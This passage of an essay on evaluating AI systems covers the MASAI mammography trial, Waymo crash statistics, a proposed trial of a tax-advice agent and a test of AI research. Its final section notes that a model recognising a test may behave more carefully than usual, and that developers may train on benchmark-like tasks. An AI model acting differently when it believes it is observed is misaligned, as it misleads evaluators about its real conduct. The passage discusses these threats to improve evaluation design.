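Other results favoured AI support more clearly. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women, 98.5%. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

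The MASAI trial compared two radiologists with software working alongside one or two radiologists. Its results are good evidence that software can replace much of the second reading. They don't show that the software can screen women by itself, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and a radiologist decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests what the radiologists may have added. In this retrospective study, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If the software alone had cleared every mammogram with a lower score, it would have missed about one in eight of those cancers. A newer version would have missed about one in 15. To test unaided work, a trial would need a group in which the software alone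 decided whom to call back. Researchers could first run it silently alongside the radiologists, as in the tax trial, so that no woman's screening result depended on it.

### Showing that rare failures are rare

MASAI needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare, and fatal car crashes are much rarer per mile. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same 3/n rule, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated this figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND.

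Self-driving cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to show with 80% power that they were 20% safer than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

Waymo's robotaxis have since driven 271 million miles without a human driver, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo still doesn't report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The evidence is already strong for crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where Waymo (2026) puts its rate 94% below that of human drivers in the same areas. In 220 million miles, that means about three such crashes, compared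 with about 50 for human drivers. A difference this large takes far fewer miles to establish than a 20% improvement.

The tax firm could similarly count less serious errors, which are more common, to judge the risk of a disaster. This works only if agents that make fewer minor errors also make fewer disastrous ones. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes of every severity, which is reassuring, but an agent could make very few small mistakes and still occasionally give ruinous advice.

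Testers can also easily count the two sides' failures differently. Around half of all crashes between human drivers go unreported, whereas companies have had to report even a scrape on the underside of a driverless car. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an insurance industry research institute, estimated that people would probably have told the police about only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated cars. Without a correction for this difference, the cars would have looked four or five times as dangerous as they were. After the correction, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than people over about 50 million miles. A tax firm would make the same mistake if it compared a detailed log of the agent's errors with the complaints it had received about its advisers.

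In unusual situations, the cars can ask a remote worker to help interpret the scene. Waymo says the cars still meet the industry's definition of autonomous driving, but under the working definition used here, such advice would be an intervention. The crash figures therefore describe cars with occasional human help, on the mapped city streets where Waymo operates.

Waymo combines results from many versions of its software, since dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each. Pan and colleagues say that evidence may no longer be valid when a model or its tools change. Both positions are reasonable, but they are harder to reconcile for AI agents because companies replace models so often. If the tax firm gets 20 suitable requests a week, its trial will take 28 weeks, and the model may be out of date by the end. The firm could freeze one version for the trial and test each later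 version on 100 new tasks. But with 100 tasks, the confidence interval would extend about eight points either way, so these tests would detect only a large drop in quality.

### A separate test for new knowledge

A client can judge whether a tax letter is acceptable, but it may take years to learn whether a research finding matters. A test of knowledge creation must also require the AI system to choose the research question, whereas most tests supply one.

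Suppose a funder gives an AI system and several research groups the same budget and a year to work on battery materials. Nobody tells them what to study. Before each study, they register with an independent body the question, why it matters, the method, the result they expect and what would prove them wrong. They then can't hide 100 failures and announce one success, or present a surprise as a prediction. The body also keeps every instruction people give the AI system and every idea the system rejects. Such a record might have settled how much people guided Anthropic's enzyme search.

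Other laboratories then try to reproduce the findings without knowing where they came from. About five years later, experts judge which findings were new and worth having, based partly on what other researchers did with them. Until then, the findings should appear under neutral names, because a famous AI company's announcement could attract undeserved attention.

Such a test would be expensive. Suppose 30% of the human groups' studies produce a finding that others can reproduce and that experts later consider worthwhile. A non-inferiority test with a margin of ten points would then need about 330 studies from each side. At $50,000 each, the replications alone would cost $33 million. With only 20 studies from each side, they would cost $2 million, but the confidence interval for the difference between the two sides would extend 28 points either way. The test would be much cheaper in mathematics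 or machine learning, though success there might not carry over to laboratory science.

The five-year wait is a bigger problem because the system will be obsolete by the time the verdict arrives. Experts could also give a provisional verdict after one year. If the early verdicts matched the five-year ones, future tests could rely on them. Without that check, I wouldn't put much weight on them, because the researchers in *TASTE* agreed so little before they discussed the proposals.

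### What can spoil a test

A model may have seen a task or its answer during training, or it may find the answer online. The Remote Labor Index blocks web pages that show the original deliverables, but Brand and Burnham point out that copies can survive elsewhere. They also found that about 5% of GDPval tasks are set at a date that has passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, and a model can now look up what happened. New requests from clients avoid this problem, because nobody had answered them when the model was trained. But the firm can use each task only once, so it can't track progress by giving the same tasks to next year's model.

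A model that recognises a test may work more carefully than it normally would. Real requests in the firm's normal software give it fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented client with an unusually neat problem. The firm can also keep sampling the agent's work after the trial to see whether the acceptance rate falls. Using real requests means putting confidential records into the system, which requires clients' consent, and continued sampling means paying experts to keep reading letters.

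Developers can train a model on tasks like those in a well-known test, which raises its score more than its ability to do the job. To prevent this, the trial's organisers can keep the tasks secret and choose the firm only after the developer has submitted a final version of the model. Outsiders then can't check whether the tasks were fair until the organisers publish them, and once they do, they need new tasks for any later trial.

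Finally, many tests contain tasks chosen because AI fails them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that designers tend to choose tasks that separate the current models from one another, even without meaning to. Drawing tasks at random solves this, but the sample will include very few of the rare, difficult cases. If 2% of requests contain a trap like Anna's deadline, a trial of 565 tasks will include only about 11.

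The firm could add 100 more trap requests and give them a combined weight of 2% in the overall result. Someone would have to decide which requests count as traps before seeing how the agent did, and the experts would have another 200 letters to read. If the agent failed half of the traps, they would account for only one percentage point of its overall failure rate, but the firm would know which requests to keep for its advisers.
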